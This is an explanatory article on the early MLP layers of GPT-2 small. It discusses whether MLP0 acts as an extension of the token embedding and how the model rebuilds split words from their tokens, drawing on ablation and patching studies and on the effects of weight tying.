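# What the early MLP layers of GPT-2 small do: extending the token embedding and rebuilding words from tokens

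## GPT-2 small and what its first layers receive

GPT-2 small is the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained all four versions only to make this prediction, using about 8 million web documents. GPT-2 small is weak by current standards, but its weights are public and fit on an ordinary computer. This made it a standard model to study in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes from its weights.

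In researchers' fairly simple picture of GPT-2 small, the first layers turn raw pieces of text into something closer to words, and the later layers work with the result. Two claims make this picture more exact, one about the first MLP layer and one about words that reach the model in pieces. Understanding either claim requires knowing what the pieces are and what happens to them as they enter the model.

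### Tokens and split words

Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes byte-pair encoding, the procedure used to build such a vocabulary. The procedure starts with a small set of basic units (for GPT-2, the 256 possible values of a byte), finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, makes that pair a new unit, and repeats. GPT-2's vocabulary consists of the 256 byte values, the 50,000 units created by merging, and a special marker for the end of a document.

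Byte-pair encoding is a compromise between using whole words and using single bytes. A model with a fixed list of words cannot represent a string outside the list, and models that worked on single bytes predicted text less well when Radford and colleagues tried them. Byte-pair encoding gives a frequent word its own token and splits a rare one into several. Without restrictions, it also wasted vocabulary slots on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so the OpenAI team forbade merges between letters and punctuation but made an exception for spaces. As a result, most GPT-2 tokens that begin a word include the space before it, which researchers often write as an underscore. The same word can therefore be tokenized differently with and without a preceding space. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the guide to a software library that Nanda wrote for experiments on such models, shows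 that the name "Claire" is one token after a space but two tokens, "Cl" and "aire", at the very start of a text.

GPT-2's tokenizer splits words according to frequency, not meaning. It turns "sapiens" into "_sap" and "iens", and "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian" (examples from Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, 2025). The model starts with one vector per token, so it has none for the word "sapiens". The vector for "_sap" must also represent the sap of a tree. The vector for "iens" has no meaning of its own, and the same four letters also end "aliens".

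The network therefore has to join the pieces, and GPT-2's design restricts where this can happen. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "_sap" can't contain information from the "iens" that follows. The last token of a word is the earliest position where the vector can represent the whole word. Names made of complete words raise the same difficulty. "_Jackson" is a single token, but whether it refers to a singer or a film director depends on whether "_Michael" or "_Peter" came before it.

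### One token on its way through layer 0

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered from zero, and each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP part. The 2019 paper mostly lists changes to OpenAI's first GPT model, so several details of the design come from the earlier paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues).

| Part | Size | Weights (approx.) |
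|---|---|---|
| Token embedding table | 50,257 tokens × 768 numbers | 38.6 million |
| Position embedding table | 1,024 positions × 768 numbers | 0.8 million |
| Attention, in each of 12 layers | 12 heads of 64 dimensions | 2.4 million |
| MLP, in each of 12 layers | 3,072 neurons | 4.7 million |

(The 2019 paper lists the model at 117 million parameters. The matrices actually add up to about 124 million.)

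Take the token "iens" at some position in a text. The model looks up the row for "iens" in the token embedding table, a vector $e$ of 768 numbers, and the row for the position in a second table, a vector $p$ of the same length. Training sets the numbers in both tables. The sum is the starting vector:

$$x = e + p$$

At this point the vector holds two facts, which token this is and where it stands, and nothing about the neighbours. Only about 51 million different starting vectors are possible, one for each combination of token and position. (The token table has a second job at the far end of the model, where the same numbers turn the final vector into scores for the next token.)

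The starting vector is the first state of what researchers call the residual stream, the running vector of 768 numbers that the model keeps at each position. No layer replaces it. Each attention part and each MLP part takes the current vector as input, computes an output of the same length, and adds that output on. For layer 0 the steps are

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \mathrm{Attn}_0(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

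$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}_0(\mathrm{LN}(x_{\text{mid}}))$$

and layer 1 then starts from $x_{\text{out}}$. Because everything is a sum, the original embedding of "iens" is still a term in the vector that reaches layer 11, along with everything the layers have added.

LN stands for LayerNorm, a rescaling step in front of every attention part and every MLP part. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned shift:

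$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\odot$ means multiplication element by element. Of the four steps, only the division is nonlinear. Doubling the input vector leaves the output almost unchanged, so a layer responds to the proportions of what is in the stream and hardly at all to its overall size. If some component adds a very large vector, the token embedding becomes a smaller share of every later layer's input, even though the full embedding is still in the stream.

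Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each of the 12 heads in a layer computes three vectors of 64 numbers at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "iens", a head scores that position and each earlier one by comparing the key there with the query at "iens". It then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, averages the values with those weights, and maps the average back to 768 numbers. If a head gives "_sap" most of the weight, information about "_sap" ends up in the vector at "iens". Because the weights sum to 1, a head cannot give zero weight to everything. Even a token alone in a prompt goes through attention, with all the weight on itself.

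The MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron, an old name for a simple kind of neural network) does the opposite job. It works on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere, and moves nothing between them. Writing $x$ for the vector that comes out of LayerNorm,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns 768 numbers into 3,072, one for each neuron. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones to almost zero. The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ brings the result back to 768 numbers. Equivalently, each neuron has an input direction that determines how strongly it responds to the current vector, and an output direction that it adds to the stream in proportion to its response. The MLP's output is the sum of these 3,072 contributions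 and a constant vector.

In layer 0, attention runs before the MLP (MLP0), so MLP0 receives $e + p$ plus the output of the 12 attention heads, which already includes some context. In GPT-J, a later model that Nanda lists for comparison, attention and MLP run in parallel on the same input, and position information enters only inside the attention heads. The first MLP of GPT-J therefore depends only on the current token, by construction. For GPT-2 small, the claim that MLP0 responds mainly to the current token is empirical and could turn out to be false.

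### Ablation, patching and superposition

Most of the evidence on such claims comes from interventions on the running model. Ablation replaces a component's output with a neutral value to find out what the model loses. The value may be zero, the component's average output over some set of texts, or its output on another randomly chosen text. This choice can change the result. In Nanda's example, an activation that always lies between 100 and 102 carries almost no information, yet setting it to zero may break everything downstream that relies on it as a constant.

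In a demonstration in the TransformerLens notebook, setting the values of one attention head in layer 0 to zero raised the model's average loss per token from 3.999 to 5.453 on a single sentence from the abstract of the GPT-2 paper. This means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of a little over four. One sentence is weak evidence, and the result does not separate the damage that passes through MLP0 from the damage that reaches later layers directly. Still, it suggests that attention in layer 0 matters to the model's predictions.

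Activation patching runs the model on two prompts, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second run's answer moves toward the first's. If the prompts are well matched, this shows whether the copied value carries the difference between them. In the notebook's example, the prompts differ in one name ("Mary gave a bottle of milk to" and "John gave a bottle of milk to"). In the early layers, patching changes the answer only when it replaces the vector at that name. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then carry the information to the end of the sentence.

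A model uses superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions or neurons. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this token ends a place name". With more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so the features interfere, but this does little harm as long as few are present at once. GPT-2 small can hardly avoid superposition, because it has to distinguish 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, on top of any other features it represents.

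### The two claims

The first of the two claims, which concerns only MLP0, is that its output at a position mostly encodes the token there, so later layers can use it as they would an embedding. MLP0 would then act as an extension of the embedding table, although it is inside layer 0.

An early hint about the role of the first MLP layer, MLP0, came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Knocking out any single MLP layer except MLP0 left the model good at this task. This would be expected if all the later layers depend on MLP0 for information about which tokens are present, but MLP0 could also matter for a different reason.

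The other claim, called detokenization, is that early attention heads and neurons combine the tokens of a split word, a name or a common phrase into one representation, usually at the last token. Kamoda and colleagues trace the term to Elhage and colleagues, who found neurons in their own model that responded to "Libertarian", which its tokenizer split into "Libert" and "arian". Nanda compares such neurons to sensory neurons because they convert raw input into a more usable form.

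Researchers already design experiments with this idea in mind. The TransformerLens notebook advises beginners to pick prompts whose key words are single tokens, because assembling longer words in the early layers makes other behaviour messier to study. Wang and colleagues likewise used only single-token names, places and objects. This is sensible for studying other behaviour, but it means that some of the most detailed work on GPT-2 small has left out detokenization.

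The two claims are in some tension. If MLP0's output depends almost entirely on the current token, MLP0 cannot be doing much to join "_sap" to "iens". But if the attention heads in layer 0 have already moved information from "_sap" to "iens", MLP0 can respond to both tokens there. Both claims can still be roughly right, because most tokens in ordinary English text are whole words that don't need joining, and much of the joining could happen in layers 1, 2 and beyond. Any disagreement is therefore about how much of MLP0's output the current token explains, how many early neurons respond to particular sequences of tokens, and how many layers the model needs to finish a word.

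The answers determine how much of the network researchers can understand by going through its possible inputs. A component that depends on one token has 50,257 possible inputs, which a computer can go through quickly. A component that depends on two adjacent tokens has about 2.5 billion, though most of those pairs never occur in real text, and one that depends on three has over 100 trillion.

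## How the first MLP layer can extend the token embedding

The idea that MLP0 belongs with the embedding table started as an aside in a forum discussion between two researchers, Neel Nanda and Aryaman Arora, about GPT-Neo 125M, an open model about as large as GPT-2 small. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector by the output matrix to see what a model would predict if it stopped there. In GPT-Neo this gave nonsense at every layer before the last. Nanda didn't find this so strange and wrote that MLP0 in GPT-2 is "basically part of the embed", so in another model the last layer might be part of the output matrix.

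When Arora asked what this meant, Nanda answered, with "medium confidence", that attention in layer 0 of GPT-2 does little and that MLP0 holds most of the information about which token is at each position. The evidence was informal. Ablating MLP0 ruins the model's predictions, unlike ablating other MLP layers, and tasks that ought to depend on token identity depend on MLP0. Arora also asked whether the same was true of the other GPT-2 sizes, but Nanda hadn't checked.

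TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* has a fuller version. In this notebook, Nanda retraces the work of Wang and colleagues on completing sentences with the right name. The experiment uses eight prompts in matched pairs. One pair is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with "Mary gave", so the right answers are "Mary" and "John". The two prompts differ only in the token where a name is repeated. Nanda patched the output of one MLP layer at one position at a time. Patching most MLP layers made little difference, but patching MLP0 at that token made a large one.

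Nanda considered this result misleading about the task, since MLP0 seems to matter for nearly everything GPT-2 small does. His best guess in the notebook is that later layers get a token's identity mostly from MLP0's output and only slightly from the embedding itself. He calls the evidence only suggestive and asks for someone to investigate the question properly.

The patching result is a bit more informative, because the patch replaces only MLP0's output and leaves the raw embedding of the original name in the residual stream. If later layers took the name from the raw embedding, the patch would have little effect. So for these names, at least, later layers rely on what MLP0 adds. Eight prompts with common first names can't show how general this is. There is less evidence for the other half of the guess, that layer-0 attention does little. It fits poorly with the other TransformerLens notebook,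 where removing a single layer-0 head raised the loss by a large amount.

### The trouble with one shared matrix

Nanda tentatively attributes this to GPT-2's tied embedding, which means the model uses the same matrix at the input and the output. Nanda calls this practice "wildly unprincipled" in a glossary, because the relation between a token and its successor is not symmetric. For example, "_The" often follows a full stop but almost never precedes one.

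To see the problem, remove all 12 layers. What remains is the direct path from the embedding table to the output scores. It depends only on the current token, so the best it could do is learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. Leaving out LayerNorm and the position embedding, the score for token $j$ when the current token is $i$ is

$$s(j \mid i) = e_j \cdot e_i$$

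A dot product is the same in either order. "_Obama" should get a high score after "_Barack", but the direct path can only do this by giving "_Barack" the same high score after "_Obama", where it is nearly always wrong. If each token had a separate output vector $u_j$, the score would be $u_j \cdot e_i$, without this constraint. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model with no layers and a shared matrix cannot reproduce the bigrams of real language.

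The symmetry is a little less exact in the actual GPT-2. Equal scores don't guarantee equal probabilities, because a token's probability also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. The final LayerNorm also adds a fixed bonus to each token's score, regardless of the current token. For the prompts in the TransformerLens notebook, this bonus is higher for "_John" than for "_Mary" by 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Because such a bonus favours "_Obama" over "_Barack" equally after every token, it can't make "_Obama" more likely specifically after "_Barack".

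The direct path also tends to predict the input token itself. The score of a token for itself is $e_i \cdot e_i = |e_i|^2$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $e_i$ and $e_j$, token $j$ can beat this score only if its vector is longer than $e_i$ by a factor of more than $1/\cos\theta$. Arora measured an average cosine of 0.225 between the embeddings of GPT-2 small, so in a typical pair the other vector would have to be over four times as long. Arora accordingly found that the logit lens, applied to the raw embeddings, nearly always returns the token that went in. (There are a few exceptions, including some words with a leading space, where the version without the space has a longer vector in almost the same direction.)

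English rarely repeats a word immediately, so this is a bad prediction at almost every position. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a study of one late attention head in GPT-2 small, notes that the effect is weaker for words such as "of" and "the", whose vectors are shorter.

### Where a correction could go

Now put MLP0 back. Writing $m(x)$ for $\mathrm{MLP}_0(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, the score becomes

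$$s'(j \mid i) = e_j \cdot e_i + e_j \cdot m(e_i)$$

The new term, $e_j \cdot m(e_i)$, is generally different from $e_i \cdot m(e_j)$. For example, a neuron's input direction could match "_Barack" while its output direction points towards the vector of "_Obama". This neuron would raise the score of "_Obama" when the current token is "_Barack", but it would add almost nothing when the current token is "_Obama" because its activation would be close to zero. Other neurons could add a vector that points against $e_i$, which would cancel the prediction that the current token repeats.

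A linear map is enough to break the symmetry. An attention head that attends to its own position multiplies the normalised vector there by a fixed matrix, and nearly any matrix that isn't symmetric would do. A nonlinear layer can also correct different groups of tokens in different ways.

This explains why some part of the network should correct the direct path, but not why it should be the first MLP. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum that reaches the output, so MLP11 could make the same correction. McDougall and colleagues considered whether certain heads in the last layers formed to make this correction by suppressing a repeat of the current token. They also found weaker versions of these heads in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so tying can't be the only reason they formed.

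GPT-Neo 125M is another awkward case. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) reports that it also has a shared matrix, but Nanda's glossary lists GPT-Neo as untied. If its last layer acts partly as an output matrix, as Nanda suggested on the forum, then the model learned to handle the same problem at the end of the network instead of the beginning.

The argument that the first layer extends the shared embedding also depends on how input and output vectors should differ. Two tokens should have similar output vectors if they are likely in similar contexts, but similar input vectors if they have similar effects on the text that follows. For example, "_a" and "_an" come after much the same words, but the words after them begin with different sounds.

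If training shapes the embedding matrix mostly for predicting the next token, its vectors will be badly organised as inputs to the layers. Re-encoding each token once at the start would then help every later layer. MLP0 would be a natural place to do this because it is the first part of the network with thousands of nonlinear units.

### Models with separate matrices

One could test this by training two models that differ only in whether the embedding and unembedding share a matrix, then ablating MLP0 in each. If tying explains MLP0's role, the ablation should hurt the untied model much less. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so Nanda's explanation is still a guess, though there is evidence on parts of it.

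The output job does seem to dominate when one matrix handles both input and output. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared two training runs of the open model OLMo-1B, one with a shared (tied) matrix and one with separate (untied) input and output matrices. They fitted a linear map from one matrix to another, then measured the cosine similarity between each token's vectors. The shared matrix had an average similarity of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. Comparing GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) with Pythia-2.8B (untied) gave 0.637 for the output matrix and 0.507 for the input matrix.

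The likely cause is that early in training, the matrix learns mostly from its use at the output. During the first 1,000 training steps of a tied OLMo-1B, that use produced about 70% of the gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights). To test this explanation, Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input part of the gradient by five and trained for 10,000 steps. The matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction but small, and each figure comes from a single run.

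The same team also used the tuned lens to measure a disadvantage of tying at the input. This version of the logit lens fits a linear map and a constant at each layer to translate that layer's vectors into the form the output matrix expects. At the input, the prediction from the best translation still differed from the model's final prediction by about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The Barack–Obama problem can't explain why the tied model did worse, because the fitted map doesn't have to be symmetric. The result fits better with the argument about inputs, that a linear map can extract less about the upcoming text from tied embeddings.

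However, the gap persisted through the early layers and narrowed gradually. If the first MLP alone repaired the embedding, we would expect the gap to close after the first layer. OLMo-1B may differ from GPT-2 small, though. The two runs also used different versions of the training data, and Lopardo and colleagues did not examine the first MLP separately.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in several models with separate input and output embedding matrices, a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal. The direct path therefore gives a token a score near zero for following itself. Training seems to prevent self-prediction when the two matrices can differ, which supports the view that sharing one matrix creates a problem for GPT-2.

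The evidence that tying is not the full explanation is weaker. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a method for working out what a head does from its weights. The method starts by passing the token embeddings through the first MLP, and the paper does this for GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2 and a smaller version of Llama-3.1. Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so if this step is right for Pythia, the first MLP must have a similar role there for some other reason. But the step follows earlier studies, so its use for Pythia is only weak support.

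For Llama-3.1 70B, the method gave better results without the first MLP. The Llama 3 models also have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so tying probably doesn't explain why the 70B model differs from the smaller one. Re-encoding tokens early may be useful in any model, because all later layers can use the result without repeating the work. In that case, tying would add to the re-encoding MLP0 does, but MLP0 would do some of it even without tying.

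### The effective embedding and its variants

Whatever the cause, the claim provides a way to calculate what later layers receive from a single token. For a token $t$ at position $i$, the vector that reaches MLP0 is $e_t + p_i + a$, where $a$ is the combined output of the layer-0 attention heads. Setting $p_i$ and $a$ to zero leaves only $e_t$, and the vector after layer 0 is then the effective embedding:

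$$E'(t) = e_t + \mathrm{MLP}_0(\mathrm{LN}(e_t))$$

Researchers use the extended embedding $E'$ to learn from the weights alone how a later component treats particular tokens. For an attention head, the query and key weights combine into one matrix $W_{QK}$. The head's score for attending from token $t$ back to token $s$ is roughly $E'(t)^\top W_{QK}\, E'(s)$, ignoring LayerNorm and biases.

The older alternative is to put the raw embeddings into the same formula. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, did this for all the weights of a model, mostly GPT-2 medium, and found many of them interpretable. If the extended-embedding claim is correct, this approach partly misdescribes the inputs of later layers. Its success doesn't refute the claim, because the raw embedding is still in the residual stream and the shared embedding matrix is the right one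 for interpreting what a layer writes towards the output.

There are several versions of the effective embedding, and papers don't always use the same one.

| Version | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $e_t + m(e_t)$ | Position and all layer-0 attention |
| MLP output only | $m(e_t)$ | The same, plus the raw embedding |
| Self-attention | $y_t + m(y_t)$, where $y_t = e_t + a_t$ | Position and every other token |
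| Averaged over positions | Mean over $i$ of $e_t + p_i + m(e_t + p_i)$ | Layer-0 attention and differences between positions |

McDougall and colleagues use the MLP output alone because GPT-2 small predicts text just as well when they subtract $e_t$ from the stream right after layer 0.

In the self-attention version, each head puts all its attention weight on the current token. The term $a_t$ is then the sum of the heads' values for $t$, mapped back to 768 numbers, and the keys and queries have no effect. This keeps the part of layer-0 attention that depends only on the current token. But a head that normally attends to the previous token now attends to the current one, so it adds a vector it seldom adds in real text. It isn't obvious in advance whether this is better than leaving attention out.

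Running the model on a one-token prompt to get the self-attention version also puts the token in first position, where GPT-2 behaves oddly, according to the TransformerLens notebook. McDougall and colleagues avoided this by letting each token attend to itself and to a marker at the start of the text. They ran the model up to layer 10, so the resulting vector also includes the contributions of nine more layers.

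They then tested this vector and the effective embedding as substitutes for their late head's input, on examples where the head is especially useful. The head's attention to the important tokens averaged 0.21. It typically fell by 0.09 with the effective embedding and by 0.06 with the longer calculation. A single-token vector computed either way therefore loses much of what this head responds to.

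$\mathrm{LN}(e_t)$ is also a slightly unnatural input, because every input to MLP0 in training included a position embedding. Averaging the output over all 1,024 positions avoids this but takes 1,024 times as much compute. Adding the average position vector to $e_t$ and running MLP0 once takes less compute, but gives a different result because MLP0 is nonlinear.

One can also skip the formula and average MLP0's actual output over every occurrence of a token in a large sample of text. This average approximates MLP0's output on that sample with lower squared error than any other function of the token alone. But it also includes the effect of the token's typical neighbours. The row for "iens" would partly reflect the "_sap" that often comes before it, which a single-token description should exclude. Rare tokens are also a problem because they may hardly occur in the sample.

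TransformerLens changes the model's weights as it loads them. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* explains that the library centres the output matrix and merges the LayerNorm parameters into neighbouring weights. The model's predictions stay the same, but the input and output matrices no longer match, so checking the symmetry argument in code requires the original weights.

### MLP0 as a table

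If MLP0's input depends only on the token, then MLP0 is equivalent to a table with one row of 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens. The table has 38.6 million entries, the same number as the embedding matrix, while MLP0 has about 4.7 million parameters. Computing the whole table takes about 240 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. Anyone can then look up MLP0's output for a token without reasoning about GELU or individual neurons.

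A second embedding matrix would give the model the same kind of table directly, with every entry free to take any value, but it would add many parameters. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that Pythia-160M, which has the same width as GPT-2 small, has 162.3 million parameters with two matrices and would have 123.7 million with one. The second matrix therefore adds 38.6 million parameters, about eight times as many as MLP0 has.

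MLP0 has about 94 parameters per token but has to produce a row of 768 numbers for each one, so training can't choose each row independently. It has 3,072 neurons for 50,257 tokens, and each neuron adds the same output direction for every token that activates it. A few pairs of tokens, like "_Barack" and "_Obama", could have a neuron to themselves, but most corrections have to apply to many tokens at once or come from combinations of neurons. Tokens with nearly identical embeddings will also tend to get similar rows.

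The table has only one row for "_the", but in real text MLP0 produces a somewhat different vector each time the token appears, because position and context also affect MLP0's input.

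## Tests of the extended-embedding claim

The evidence on whether MLP0 works like an embedding comes mainly from removing MLP0 and measuring the damage, and from using its output for single tokens to work out what later attention heads do. Most of the numbers come from studies of how GPT-2 small performs some narrow task. None of these studies set out to test the claim, so much of the evidence is in their appendices.

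### Removing MLP0

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between MLP0 and the other MLP layers. On their name-completion task, GPT-2 small gives the correct name a logit 3.56 higher on average than the repeated name, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable on a typical prompt. They replaced each MLP layer's output in turn with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. Replacing MLP0 made the difference negative, so the model preferred the wrong name. Replacing any other MLP layer alone had no large effect. Replacing all eleven other layers at once lowered the difference to −1.1, about the same as replacing MLP0.

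It's slightly surprising that the difference went below zero. Without any information about the names, the model should favor neither on average, so the difference should be close to zero. Some information about the names must still reach the later layers without MLP0, and those layers then use it badly.

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, tested every MLP layer on sequences of numerals, number words and months. In one prompt, three people are born in February, March and April, and the text breaks off before the birth month of a fourth. There were 1,536 prompts of each kind. They measured how far the model scores the correct next item above the last item in the prompt. To remove a layer, they replaced its output with an average over prompts with randomly chosen items of the same kind. The average still indicates that a month belongs at that position,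 but not which month. This table shows how much of the score difference the model lost:

| Layer removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 62.6% | 96.0% | 84.8% |
| MLP1 | 9.3% | 34.7% | 8.3% |
| MLP2 to MLP7 | 2.7% to 15.8% | 18.2% to 49.2% | −6.4% (a gain) to 23.9% |
| MLP8 | 25.2% | 43.2% | 41.3% |
| MLP9 | 71.3% | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| MLP10 | 32.7% | 42.1% | 32.5% |
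| MLP11 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 19.5% |

MLP0 and MLP9 stand out on all three tasks, but they seem to matter for different reasons. In 1,531 of the 1,536 prompts with numerals, the logit lens gives the last number in the prompt just before MLP9 and the next number just after it. MLP9 therefore seems to do much of the counting, although its role is less clear for number words. Removing MLP9 hurts performance about as much as removing MLP0, even though MLP9 is not an embedding, so MLP0's importance alone doesn't show that it extends the embedding. Lan and colleagues mention a "further embedding" only as a possible reason for MLP0's importance.

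*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) describes a search for the small part of each component that works out whether a noun is singular or plural. Disabling that part did the most damage in MLP0 for GPT-2 small, and in MLP1 and MLP0 for GPT-2 medium. The MLP1 result is cleaner because disabling random parts of the same size did less harm there than in MLP0. If these layers are re-encoding tokens, the larger model may spread the work over two of them.

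There is little ablation evidence from outside the GPT-2 family. *TinySQL* (2025) studied small models that turn requests into database queries. It replaced MLP outputs with averages over 200 examples and found that the first layer plays a major role in all the models, and that both layers matter for the most complex queries. With only two layers to compare, this is weak evidence about whether the first one is special.

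All of these tasks are narrow, and it would be better to know how much MLP0 matters for ordinary text. The TransformerLens notebook gives no figure for Nanda's observation that removing MLP0 ruins the model's predictions. A published table of the loss on ordinary text after removing each MLP of GPT-2 small is hard to find. (Some experiments delete whole layers, but these remove attention as well.)

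According to *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), setting the output of MLP11, the last MLP layer, to zero raises GPT-2 small's perplexity on Wikipedia text by 10.1% to 43.3%, depending on the group of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rises by about 0.10 to 0.36. GPT-2 small can evidently still predict text fairly well without one of its MLP layers, which makes Nanda's observation about MLP0 more notable.

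### How the choice of ablation changes the result

Suppose MLP0's output has two parts:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_0(x) = c + d(x)$$

Here $c$ is the average output and $d(x)$ is the part that varies between positions. Only $d(x)$ can carry information about the token, so it is the only part that matters to the extended-embedding claim. Zero ablation removes both parts, so if $c$ is large, the model could fail even if $d(x)$ were useless, as in Nanda's example of an activation that stays near 100. Mean ablation removes only $d(x)$.

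Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation partly because zero ablation gave them noisy results. GPT-2 may be unusually sensitive to this choice. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on the 1% of units most involved in various points of grammar. In five of the seven model families, the accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or higher. For GPT-2 the correlation was only 0.541, the lowest of the seven, probably because its average activations are often far from zero, while those of the five families are very close to zero.

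Mean ablation also gives the later layers inputs that did not occur in training. It replaces MLP0's output with an average over thousands of tokens, which is not its output for any actual token. At the position of "_Mary", the later layers would receive this average together with the raw embedding of "_Mary". Their output might then be worse than if they only lacked information about the name.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of harm spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of useful information. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs with opposite answers and uses one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, it should give each answer a probability of one half. Replacing the component's value with its value for the other input also adds false information, so the classifier gives the wrong answer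 a probability of one and its loss is infinite.

Their solution is to use whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x) \,\|\, M_a(x)\big) \big]$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction when the component always outputs $a$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. $a^*$ has no formula, so it is found by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than $a^*$, so any extra damage from zero or mean ablation is spoofing.

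Li and Janson applied several ablation methods to every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. For the median component, the other methods did much more damage than optimal ablation, which did 33.0% as much as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation (which uses the component's output on another random prompt), and 11.1% as much as zero ablation.

These medians don't show how much of the damage from removing MLP0 is spoofing, because MLP0 isn't a typical component. The studies on names and sequences both replaced MLP0's output with an average, so the loss of a constant can't explain their results, but spoofing could explain part of the drops.

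### Embedding or merely indispensable

Even a perfect measurement of the damage would show only that later layers depend on something from MLP0. That could be the token's identity, a step in a calculation, like MLP9's counting, or a combination of neighbouring tokens. The embedding claim is more specific. If it is true, later layers should get the token's identity from MLP0's output instead of the raw embedding, and that output should depend mostly on the current token.

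McDougall and colleagues ran the best test of the first prediction by deleting the raw embedding after layer 0. Over about three million predictions in ordinary text (the first 1,024 positions of 3,000 documents), the average loss fell very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

GPT-2 small works without the raw embedding if MLP0's output is present, but in the ablations it does badly on names and sequences when it has the raw embedding and no MLP0. The simplest explanation is that the later layers read the token from MLP0's output, as Nanda guessed. A general need for MLP0 wouldn't explain why the model can do without the raw embedding.

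Attention in layer 0 could be another source. A head that attends to its own position can copy a version of the current token's embedding into the residual stream, and subtracting $e_t$ leaves that copy in place. Wang and colleagues noticed that head 0.10 (head 10 in layer 0) attends strongly to the current token. Some layer-0 heads also matter a great deal on particular tasks, so it can't be generally true that the first attention layer does little. When Lan and colleagues removed only head 0.1 from the full model, the score difference fell by 91.9% for number words but by only 4.6% for numerals.

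Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, provide some evidence on the second prediction, about what MLP0 depends on. They gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should continue with a number above 32. They then used path patching, which changes what one component receives from another along a chosen route and leaves the other routes alone. They took the replacement values from the same sentence with 1701 as the first year.

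Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output. MLP8 to MLP11 make the later years more likely, using information that attention heads move from the "32" position. The heads' input at that position depends mostly on MLP0 to MLP3 and three layer-0 heads. The researchers found that MLP0 did not rely on any attention head, so they concluded that it depends primarily on the token embeddings.

This is a limited test of whether MLP0 uses context. GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32", and the original and replacement sentences differ only in the second token. If MLP0 combined "17" with "32", the experiment probably wouldn't have revealed it, because "17" is the same in both sentences. It does show that information about "32" reaches MLP0 without first passing through an attention head. MLP1 and MLP3 also depended on earlier MLP layers, so any re-encoding of the number probably continues after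 MLP0.

### Reading attention heads through MLP0

The other kind of evidence relies on the model's weights. If an attention head gives all its attention to one position, it multiplies the vector there by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, which combines the head's value weights with the map back to 768 numbers. Using MLP0's output for token $t$ as that vector, and ignoring LayerNorm, the head changes the score of token $j$ by

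$$h(j \mid t) = u_j \cdot W_{OV}\, m(e_t)$$

where $u_j$ is the output vector of token $j$. If later layers really use MLP0's output as an embedding, this formula should correctly describe heads whose behaviour researchers already know from experiments.

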